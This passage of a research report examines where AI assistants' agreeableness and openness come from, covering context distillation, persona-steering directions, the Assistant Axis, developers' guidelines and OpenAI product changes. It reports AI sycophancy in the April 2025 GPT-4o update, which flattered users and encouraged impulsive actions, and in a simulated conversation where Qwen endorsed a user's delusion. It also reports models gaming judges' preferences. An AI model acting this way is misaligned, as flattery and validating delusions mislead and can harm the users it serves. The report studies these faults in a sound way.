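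Keluskar and colleagues' results suggest writing these prompts for both a candid character and a hostile one, so that low agreeableness isn't confused with a reaction to harsh words. Leaving out the trait's name would also help, because a model told to be "kind" can copy that word into its self-ratings. Shah and colleagues wrote their 275 characters this way, describing each person's work, tendencies and way of communicating in 50 to 150 words without assigning a level of agreeableness in advance. One character is a monk in a silent order who has taken a vow of poverty and prays for the relief of suffering. Another is a developer of trading algorithms who cares more about market liquidity than about other people's savings.

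The experiment should measure behaviour as well as self-ratings. For agreeableness, it could use the bargaining task and have people rate replies to ordinary requests without knowing which checkpoint or prompt produced them. For openness, it could measure how varied a model's story openings are. Nagao and colleagues' results show that the task itself can change how open a model seems, so the tasks must stay the same across all checkpoints and prompts. If a friendly prompt raised the questionnaire scores at every checkpoint but left the bargaining and the stories unchanged, the prompt would mostly be changing how the model describes itself.

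### Prompts trained into the weights

The crossed design treats prompts and training as separate causes, but developers can use context distillation to train a model to behave as though a prompt were present when it isn't. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the same language model serves as teacher and student. The teacher receives a prompt, such as "You are a warm and curious assistant", and answers a set of requests. The student receives only the requests and learns to give the teacher's answers. The developer can then delete the prompt, because its effect is now in the student's weights. *Position* (2025), a paper on memory in AI agents, credits Snell and colleagues with proposing in 2022 that one model serve in both roles.

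Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, changed the method so that the student learns from its own answers. The student writes an answer without the prompt, and the teacher, which does see the prompt, calculates how probable it finds each possible next token. Training then reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, which for a single choice is

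difference = sum of q × ln(q ÷ p)

where *q* is the student's probability for an option and *p* is the teacher's. Suppose there are only two options, a friendly reply and a plain one. With the prompt, the teacher is friendly 70% of the time, and without it the student is friendly 20% of the time. The difference is 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.7) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.53. If the student becomes friendly half the time, the difference falls to 0.09, and at 70% it reaches zero. The student is then as friendly without the prompt as the teacher is with it.

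Ye and colleagues tested their method on prompts for medical questions and for recognising harmful text, so their results concern accuracy rather than personality. Llama 3.1 8B answered 68.4% of the medical questions correctly without the prompt and 72.2% with it. After training with the older form of context distillation, it answered 75.2% correctly without the prompt, and the new form raised this to 76.7%. The trained models may have done better than the prompted one because they had also practised on many similar questions. If personality works the same way, training an assistant on a friendly prompt's answers could make it friendlier than the prompt alone would.

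Maiya and colleagues' character training works in much the same way, with a stronger model as the teacher. A developer can also distil a prompt unintentionally by generating example answers with a friendly system prompt, then training a model on those answers without the prompt.

This makes the results of a crossed experiment ambiguous. In the invented example, the friendly prompt raises the base model's score from 3.2 to 3.5. Suppose a developer distils exactly that effect into the weights, and giving the prompt again adds nothing. The new model scores 3.5 with or without the prompt, so all 0.3 points appear to come from training and none from the prompt. The interaction is (3.5 − 3.5) − (3.5 − 3.2) = −0.3, even though the model scores well below the top of the scale.

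The small effect of removing "You are a helpful assistant" from GPT-3.5-turbo can be interpreted the same way. It suggests that the current prompt is not the main cause of high agreeableness, but an earlier prompt may have shaped the answers OpenAI used to train the model. A developer could test this by generating two sets of example answers, one with a friendly system prompt and one with a neutral prompt, and training a copy of the same base model on each set without the prompts. Any difference between the copies' scores would then come from the prompts used to generate the answers.

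## Measurements inside the network

All the evidence so far comes from what models write, but researchers can also measure what happens inside a network while it writes. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers called activations. If kind answers produce different activations from unkind ones, a researcher can look for the same difference in a base model.

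### Finding a trait direction

The usual method starts with two sets of prompts, one asking for a trait and one for its opposite. A model answers the same questions under both, and a second model acts as judge and discards answers that don't fit their prompt. The researcher then averages the activations in one layer over each set and subtracts:

trait direction = average on answers that show the trait − average on answers that do not

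Since both sets answer the same questions, most of what they have in common, such as the topic, cancels out.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (5, 2) on warm answers and (2, −2) on cold ones. The direction from cold to warm is the difference between these averages, (3, 4), which has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A new answer's warmth score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction, divided by the length. An answer at (3, 1) scores (3 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2.6. The cold average scores −0.4 and the warm average 4.6, so the answer lies 60% of the way from cold to warm.

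Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. If the text becomes warmer, the direction helps cause warmth. Adding half the direction to the answer at (3, 1) raises its score from 2.6 to 5.1, above that of the average warm answer. Strong steering can therefore put a network in a state that ordinary text never produces, and the output may change in ways unrelated to the trait.

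Researchers compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

### What separates the assistant from other characters

*The Assistant Axis* applies this averaging to whole characters. The researchers had three finished assistants (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five prompts, and the researchers averaged its activations over the answers in which it took on the role. They also averaged its activations over answers it gave as itself.

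The researchers then looked for the direction along which the characters differed most. In all three models it ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as consultants and reviewers. On a scale with the two most extreme characters at 0 and 1, the default persona was 0.03 from the professional end. On each of the next nine directions it was at least 0.27 from either end, so it was extreme only on the first. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default persona minus the average for all the fully played characters, and it points in much the same direction as the first.

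The researchers also extracted directions for 240 traits and compared them with the default persona's activations.

| Model | Traits closest to the default persona | Traits furthest from it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganized |
| Qwen 3 32B | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy |
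| Llama 3.3 70B | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

Llama's list is mostly about agreeableness, while Gemma's is closer to conscientiousness and emotional stability, on which GPT-5 also stood out in its questionnaire answers. None of the lists of closest traits includes "curious" or "creative". "Poetic" is among the furthest traits for Gemma, and the poet is one of the five roles least like the default persona in both Gemma and Qwen.

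### Adding the axis to base models

Post-training might have created this axis, or the base model might already have had something like it. To find out, the researchers took the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the matching base models.

The researchers gave the base models the openings "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", which call for a self-description without saying who is speaking. Each base model wrote 400 continuations of each opening at every steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised the continuations in a few words and sorted them into eight to ten categories. When a continuation listed several traits, only the first three counted.

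Steering toward the assistant end made both models more likely to describe supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and less likely to describe a religious purpose.

| Trait | Base Gemma 2 27B | Base Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness (friendly, kind, helpful) | Named more often | Named more often |
| Openness (creative, curious, open-minded) | No change reported | Named less often |
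| Extraversion (energetic, outgoing, enthusiastic) | Named less often | No change reported |
| Neuroticism (anxious, impatient, stubborn) | Named less often | No change reported |

These base models had no post-training, so the link between this direction and kindness must have formed during pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that the assistant mainly builds on helpful human characters already present in the base model, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI. The steered models described themselves as therapists and consultants, which suggests that the link came from human sources, although the training text may have included chatbot conversations.

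Steering Llama toward the assistant made it name more agreeable traits but fewer open ones. If pretraining text had taught the models a single kind and curious character, steering should have increased both. Lee and colleagues' scenario test gave a similar result for a smaller Llama 3 model, whose agreeableness rose slightly in post-training while its openness fell by 17 points.

The drop in openness may partly come from counting only three traits per continuation, which limits the total to 1,200 across the 400 continuations at each steering strength. Suppose 400 of those traits are agreeable, 200 are open and 600 are something else. If steering raises the agreeable traits to 600 and the others keep their proportions, the open traits fall to 600 × 200 ÷ 800 = 150. Openness would drop by a quarter only because agreeable traits made up more of the total. The drop is still evidence against a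 shared package, since openness should have risen too, but it doesn't show that becoming more like the assistant makes a model less curious.

The choice of characters also affects the result. The axis is the difference between the default persona and an average character, and the 275 roles include narcissists and saboteurs as well as poets and bohemians. Almost any polite speaker is kinder than a saboteur and less artistic than a poet. If the roles had been nurses and accountants, the axis might have pointed less toward kindness and more toward openness. Repeating the test with ordinary people as the characters would show how much the choice matters.

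### Directions that form early in pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* uses 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B to study when directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour appear. Evil and impoliteness are close to low agreeableness, and sycophancy is excessive accommodation, but none of the four traits measures openness.

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue a sentence about him. For impoliteness, they described Alex as having no patience for pleasantries in one version and as warm and attentive in another. The model then continued a sentence in which, for example, a confused listener asks Alex to repeat a simple explanation. GPT-4.1 mini scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only the coherent ones that fitted the description.

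The first usable directions appeared within 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion of the 5.9 trillion tokens. They may have existed earlier, because the method does not work until the model can write coherent sentences. Humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

The earliest directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Two random directions among thousands of activations would have a cosine near 0, so the early directions were related to the final ones but still far from them. Even so, the early directions could steer the finished assistant. The researchers found broadly the same pattern in Apertus 8B, except that directions for evil from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

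Instruction tuning weakened the effect of only the impoliteness direction, which the researchers attribute to the polite example answers. Steering toward evil and sycophancy became less effective only after preference training with DPO. The finding on impoliteness fits the results for Tulu 2, whose agreeableness rose during instruction tuning and then hardly changed. The two studies measure different things, but both suggest that a model learns its manners from example answers.

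However, a model can have an effective direction for a trait and almost never show it. Evil was the easiest of the four traits to steer toward, yet the fully pretrained Olmo base model scored only 1.6 out of 100 for evil without steering. An early direction for kindness therefore wouldn't explain why kindness became the default.

A trait may not even have a single direction. When the researchers extracted directions for evil from descriptions, dialogues and short stories, the three had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, although each could steer the model. They also brought out different kinds of evil, and some produced more cruelty for its own sake than others. A direction for agreeableness could likewise represent warmth, modesty or obedience, depending on the researcher's examples. Steering with the evil directions also made the text less coherent, with average coherence scores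 between 56 and 72 out of 100, depending on the type of example.

### Which traits finished assistants show without steering

To learn an assistant's default, a researcher also has to score answers that nobody has steered. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports such scores for 53 traits in two finished assistants, Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The traits include agreeableness, defined through warmth and cooperation, and openness, defined through curiosity and imagination.

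For each trait, the models answered questions that gave them a chance to show it, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 100. A trait counted as a default if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from the strongest steering. It counted as steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. The method did not work on a few traits.

The two models differed most on the 19 general traits, the group that includes agreeableness and openness. Three of these were defaults in Qwen3 and seven were defaults in gpt-oss. On several narrower traits related to agreeableness and openness, the results were the same for both models.

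| Narrower trait | Related to | Result in both models |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy toward someone seeking help | Agreeableness | Default |
| Patience, gentleness and respect toward a child | Agreeableness | Default |
| Curiosity while carrying out a task | Openness | Default |
| Creativity and playfulness toward a child | Openness | Steerable |

Both models show every part of agreeableness by default, but only part of openness. They look into a task without being pushed, but neither is especially playful or imaginative unless steered. In gpt-oss, steering raised creativity and playfulness by 40 points, the second-largest gain of any trait. If this holds for other assistants, a high openness score on a questionnaire may reflect both curiosity that the assistant shows in its behavior and imagination that it mostly just claims to have.

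The wording of the questions could produce the same split. One curiosity question asks how the model would explore whether a table comparing two tools misses anything important, and a competent answer will look curious. One creativity question asks for help remembering the order of the planets, which a plain list would answer. To compare the two traits fairly, the questions would have to give the model equal opportunity to show each.

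Zeng and colleagues also had a psychologist, who hadn't seen the results, judge 17 traits that a therapist might show. The psychologist considered seven of them desirable, including all six that were defaults in both models. Six traits picked at random from the 17 would all be desirable about once in 1,800 times. The models were answering imagined patients rather than describing themselves, so the flattering profile isn't confined to self-ratings. But only one psychologist took part, and gpt-oss scored its own answers as well as the other model's. If gpt-oss scores a reply as empathetic because it sounds like a typical assistant, the scores will exaggerate how kind both models are.

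Steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. When Zeng and colleagues added the empathy direction to gpt-oss, its empathy score fell by 8 points, and adding the humour direction lowered its humour score by 27. The model already scored high on both traits, so it had little room to improve, and the added activations may have disturbed its writing. They did not test random directions of the same size, which would have shown how much any addition of that size disturbs the writing.

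### Kindness and giving way to the user

In the same audit, empathy and patience were defaults, but sycophancy was steerable in both models. This fits the earlier evidence that an assistant's kindness is partly separate from its tendency to give way to users.

*The Assistant Axis* tracked the assistant's position on the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the users. The assistant stayed near its default position during coding and writing, but moved away when users talked about emotional problems or pressed it on whether it was conscious. In one conversation, the simulated user became convinced that they were uncovering a new form of AI awareness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen moved far from its default and told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind."

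The researchers then replayed the user's messages while limiting how far Qwen's activations could move from the assistant end of the axis. Whenever the position fell below a set minimum, they raised it to that minimum. With this limit, Qwen responded more cautiously and no longer encouraged the delusion. In this conversation, leaving the default persona made the model more accommodating. This is a single example, and the axis may not relate to sycophancy in the same way elsewhere.

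The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, and clearly defined tasks kept the models near their default. Rating statements from 1 to 5 is a clearly defined task, so a questionnaire may measure an assistant when it is most like its default persona. The scores might not describe it well late in an emotional conversation.

### Predicting a trait from the training data

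Trait directions could also help explain how the default personality forms. In the original persona-vectors paper, Anthropic used them to detect changes in behaviour caused by further training, and later researchers describe them as a way to filter training data. That work focused on faults such as sycophancy and invented facts, but the same approach could apply to agreeableness and openness.

One way would be to run the example answers from instruction tuning through the base model, measure their position on a trait direction, and compare it with the model's own answers to the same requests:

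expected shift = average position of the example answers − average position of the model's own answers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the example answers average 3.0 on warmth and the model's own answers average 1.2. Training on the examples should then make the model warmer, by an amount that depends on how long it trains. If the same examples average 1.5 on openness and the model's own answers average 2.0, training should also make it less open.

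Lee and colleagues used a text classifier on Tulu 2's example answers and found little to explain the rise in agreeableness. The classifier may have missed a considerate tone in answers about code or history. A warmth direction might detect that tone, so applying one to the same answers would be a useful check.

A direction can also reflect something other than the intended trait. In Gemma, the second most important direction among the 240 traits runs from literal, efficient and concise to curious, exploratory and generous. Longer answers could score as more curious just because they are longer, so a researcher would need to compare answers of equal length. The researcher would also need to test the prediction by training three copies of the base model: one on all the examples, one with the warmest examples removed, and one with the same number of examples removed at random. If the second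 copy came out clearly less agreeable than the third, the warm answers would be a cause of the trait.

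## Deployed assistants and what their developers say

Only a developer could run that experiment on ChatGPT or Claude, since nobody else has the base models and the example answers. Outsiders have to rely on the companies' published guidelines for how an assistant should behave and published notes on product changes. The guidelines show whether a company wanted a kind or curious assistant. A product change made for practical reasons can serve as a natural experiment, because it allows a comparison of the assistant before and after.

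### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI sets out its aims in the Model Spec, first published in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document contains a small set of fixed rules, mostly against serious harm, and a larger set of defaults, which apply when neither the user nor the developer has asked for anything else. The defaults include showing warmth that suits the context and avoiding sycophancy.

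Under OpenAI's written guidelines, the assistant may adjust its tone to hints in the conversation, but only an explicit instruction can override its defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. A user who writes curtly may therefore get a cooler reply, but the assistant should still correct a user who sounds sure of a mistake. The guidelines treat kindness as separate from deferring to the user.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool". Its general principles are to be as helpful as possible, limit harm and choose sensible defaults. None of these is a personality trait, so personality comes in only through the defaults.

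Anthropic gives character a larger role than OpenAI does. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests how closely models follow their developers' guidelines, quotes the company as building "curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness" into its models. Anthropic trains them using a constitution, a written set of principles. Its aims are much the same as those in its 2024 account of character training for Claude 3. Anthropic also trains Claude to respond warmly, so it has sought both agreeableness and openness. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi likewise contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

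The contrast grew when OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models must understand human intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI organised the new version around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and care.

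Care is the closest of the five Model Spec values to agreeableness. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on. Reliable work is closer to conscientiousness. None of the five values resembles openness.

OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI reasoned that the right manner depends on each user's language, culture and preferences, which the model should work out from feedback and context. After comparing the two versions, thezvi lists kindness, "love humanity" and "be curious" among the things OpenAI took out, though he says the last two were "not entirely removed". He objects that loving humanity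 isn't a matter of style.

If he is right about the cuts, OpenAI has removed much of the wording that asked most directly for the two traits. This makes it possible to test the effect of deliberate design. If later GPT models still score high on openness, the instruction to be curious probably wasn't what kept the score high. But OpenAI trains new models partly on answers written by existing ones, so a new model could pick up curiosity from an older one even after the instruction was removed.

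The dates also limit how much the Model Spec can explain, since the published document can't have created a profile that already existed. Huang and colleagues found high agreeableness in GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023, the year before OpenAI published the first version. In Sakai and colleagues' tests, that model scored within 0.11 points of GPT-5 on both traits. However, OpenAI may have had unpublished guidelines with similar aims, and a score of 4.6 out of 5 leaves little room for an increase.

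### How the documents enter training

OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people to read, and deliberately left out how it trains each behaviour. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. OpenAI first instruction-tunes a model on answers from people and existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. It chooses the rewards by considering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users.

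A warm answer can therefore earn a reward twice in the same stage of training, once because the Model Spec asks for warmth and once because users like it. Deliberate character design and the side effect of pleasing users both make the model warmer, so a questionnaire given to the finished model cannot show how much each contributed. OpenAI could find out by training one copy without the reward for following the style guidance and another without the reward for pleasing users.

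The link between documents and traits is more direct for Claude, because Anthropic trains it on descriptions of the traits themselves. Maiya and colleagues showed that this kind of training can change the persona of open-weight models. Anthropic therefore has a stated aim and a method that works in other models, but this doesn't show how much of Claude's openness comes from the training. Comparing Claude 2 with Claude 3, the first model to have character training, would help a little, although Anthropic changed much else between them.

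A model can also fail to follow its developer's stated aims. OpenAI says training may lag behind revisions to its Model Spec, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can't cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI tests its models on scenarios based on the Model Spec and reports broad improvement over time, though it concedes that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. OpenAI is also evaluating its own models against its own rules in these tests.

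When OpenAI published the October rewrite of its model guidelines, it said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the changes and that it was exploring new training methods, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Personality scores from late 2026 would therefore mostly reflect the older guidelines, including anything in them about kindness and curiosity.

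### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented change to a deployed assistant's personality was accidental. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had not intended GPT‑4o to be sycophantic. In February, according to The Decoder, the company wrote in its Model Spec that the assistant should be "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explains that it had meant to make the default personality "more intuitive and effective". It had designed that personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values, and it concedes that each of these qualities can have unintended side effects. This is direct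 evidence that OpenAI wanted a supportive assistant, and that its written aims did not determine how the assistant behaved.

OpenAI's second report, on what it had missed, describes several training changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

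An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a sycophantic answer earns 0.30 less than an honest one from the primary signal but 0.20 more from users' thumbs. If *w* is the weight on the thumbs and 1 − *w* is the weight on the primary signal, then

reward gap = −0.30 × (1 − w) + 0.20 × w

The next table applies the amplification formula for preference training, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that is sycophantic 10% of the time.

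| Weight on thumbs | Reward gap | Sycophantic answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 6% |
| 0.7 | +0.05 | 15% |
| 1 | +0.20 | 45% |

With equal weights, honest answers still get a higher total reward, but sycophantic ones are about ten times as common as they would be without the thumbs ratings. A new reward can therefore make a model more sycophantic even if honest answers always score higher overall. OpenAI gives no weights in either report and may combine its signals differently.

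Developers collecting ordinary preference data can pay one person to write a prompt and another to judge the answers, but a ChatGPT user who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does both. The newsletter Interconnects argues that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, and Shapira and colleagues conjectured something similar about raters who share the mistaken belief in the prompt. OpenAI's account fits this idea but isn't a test of it, because the company changed the memory and the data at the same time.

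Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them instead of improving their answers. Asking the same kind of people whether they like the result would not reveal this.

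The reactions of ChatGPT's users are some of the few available on a real assistant. Völkel and Kaya's 30 participants showed no overall preference for a warm film chatbot over a polite one. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, liked a more agreeable model enough to influence a release. In its first report, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback, so a preference seen in single conversations may fade with longer use.

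### Separating the model from its prompt

OpenAI changed both the weights and the system prompt within a few days, and the order matters for working out the cause.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April | Released the new model |
| Sunday 27 April, late at night | Changed the system prompt to limit the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning to an earlier model, which took about 24 hours |

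Interconnects confirms that the April release had new weights, not just a new prompt. The sudden change probably did not come from the pretraining text, because each such update involves new post-training. However, the "fresher data" could have included almost anything.

According to *OpenAI Rolled Back and Committed to Training Method Changes* (2026), a set of secondhand research notes, OpenAI told the model in the original prompt to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". In the replacement, OpenAI told it to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI therefore kept the request for warmth while trying to suppress the flattery.

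The original instruction could have encouraged agreement, since a model that matches an angry user's tone may end up endorsing the anger. OpenAI removed that instruction and added a warning in the same edit, so measuring the result couldn't separate the effects of the two changes, and the company gives no measurement. It replaced the model a day later, which suggests that the new prompt wasn't enough, but it may have decided on the replacement before the prompt had time to work.

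The new model ran with the original prompt for about two days and with the revised prompt for roughly one more. Researchers could have separated the effects of the prompt and the training by measuring sycophancy in both the new model and the earlier one under each prompt. They could also have given both models a Big Five questionnaire. If the sycophantic model's agreeableness score had matched the earlier model's, that would have been strong evidence that the questionnaire doesn't detect excessive agreement.

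The episode partly supports the by-product explanation, because a reward for pleasing users seems to have made a commercial assistant more accommodating. But OpenAI also credits another reward with restraining the same tendency. The episode therefore doesn't show that preference training always makes assistants sycophantic, or that ChatGPT's normal agreeableness comes from whatever went wrong in April. OpenAI reports nothing about curiosity or imagination in either account, so the episode has little bearing on openness.

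### Changing the prompt and offering a choice

On 22 January 2026, OpenAI changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's models, to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone. OpenAI announced the change in its *Model Release Notes* under the heading "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update". If the heading is complete, the weights stayed the same and any difference came from the prompt. This confirms that OpenAI adjusts part of its assistant's personality, at least how it talks, through the prompt. The entry doesn't include the prompt text or any trait scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

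On 10 February, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant again, this time in both ChatGPT and the API, which developers use to build the model into their own products. Its tone became "more measured and grounded". These developers can write their own system prompts, so a change that reached them probably came from new weights, although OpenAI doesn't confirm this.

The default personality moved toward casual conversation and then toward restraint within three weeks, probably by different means. A researcher who tested "GPT-5.2" in the app in early January and again in late February would have tested two rather different assistants with the same name. Studies of commercial assistants should therefore report the date and exact method of access as well as the model's name.

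Users can also change the personality themselves. According to the January entry, they can choose a base style and tone and separately adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. OpenAI had promised more choice after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, saying that a single default couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. People who choose a style they like may end up with an assistant that resembles them, which could contribute to the resemblance that Fedorinina and colleagues found between 15 people and their regular chatbots.

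Researchers could also use a warmth control to run an experiment, giving the questionnaire at several warmth settings and changing nothing else. If agreeableness rose and openness did not change, the assistant would be treating them as separate traits. If openness rose too, both scores might reflect one overall good impression, as Zierahn and colleagues' merged traits suggest. Either result would show the effect of the setting but would not explain where the default scores come from.

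User feedback continued to influence the tone of OpenAI's models after the GPT-4o episode. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant with fewer caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing", and wrote that the update "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and flow. Two weeks later, OpenAI cut back on the model's teasing phrases, such as "You'll never believe...". OpenAI doesn't explain whether the feedback entered the training as a reward or only guided the staff who designed the updates. If it only guided staff, the changes would be deliberate design informed by what users like, which again mixes two of the explanations.

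### Instructions against flattery

When a developer tells a model not to flatter people, the model probably tended to flatter them without the instruction. This isn't certain, because the developer may have added the instruction as a precaution or kept it from an older model that needed it. The inference is safe for GPT-4o, because OpenAI added the instruction to the prompt two days after releasing a version that flattered people. The Model Spec's February warning suggests that the tendency predated the April update. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wrote the warning in response to existing criticism of overly agreeable models.

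OpenAI still warns against a subtler form of agreement in the October 2026 version. In one example that thezvi quotes, a user who once called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer gives the views of both supporters and critics, while the bad one quietly slants the account toward the user's party. OpenAI wants the model to take a side only if the user asks it to, not because it guesses what the user would like to hear.

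thezvi worries about what a model might infer from reading such warnings. A model that learns from many documents in which AI systems need telling not to flatter people could conclude that flattery is normal for an AI. Tice and colleagues' results support him only in part, since text about badly behaved AI systems made their base model behave worse but left it better than the ordinary model after post-training. If flattery works the same way, a warning with a clear example of the bad answer might do more good than harm.

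Flattery was still a problem in late 2026. On the day it published the new Model Spec, OpenAI also updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give shorter replies and "reduce overly flattering language", according to its notes as reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. OpenAI gives no figures for how much the model flattered people before or after the update, and doesn't say whether it changed the weights, the prompt or both.

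These corrections all target flattery and excessive agreement, not excessive curiosity or imagination. Excessive openness may annoy people less. It may also be rare in practice, which would fit the findings that assistants describe themselves as imaginative but show little imagination unless steered.

The GPT-6 update does at least allow a comparison that the GPT-4o episode didn't. OpenAI applied it to people using ChatGPT free, without signing in or on the cheap Go plan, but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. Anyone who had tested both versions before 29 October could test them again and calculate

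effect of the update = (free score after − free score before) − (paid score after − paid score before)

Suppose agreeableness fell from 4.4 to 4.2 in the free version and from 4.4 to 4.35 in the paid one. The paid model hadn't changed, so its drop of 0.05 would reflect chance or some difference in the testing. The effect of the update would be −0.2 − (−0.05) = −0.15. The replies also became shorter, so a researcher would need to check whether they had become less flattering or only shorter.
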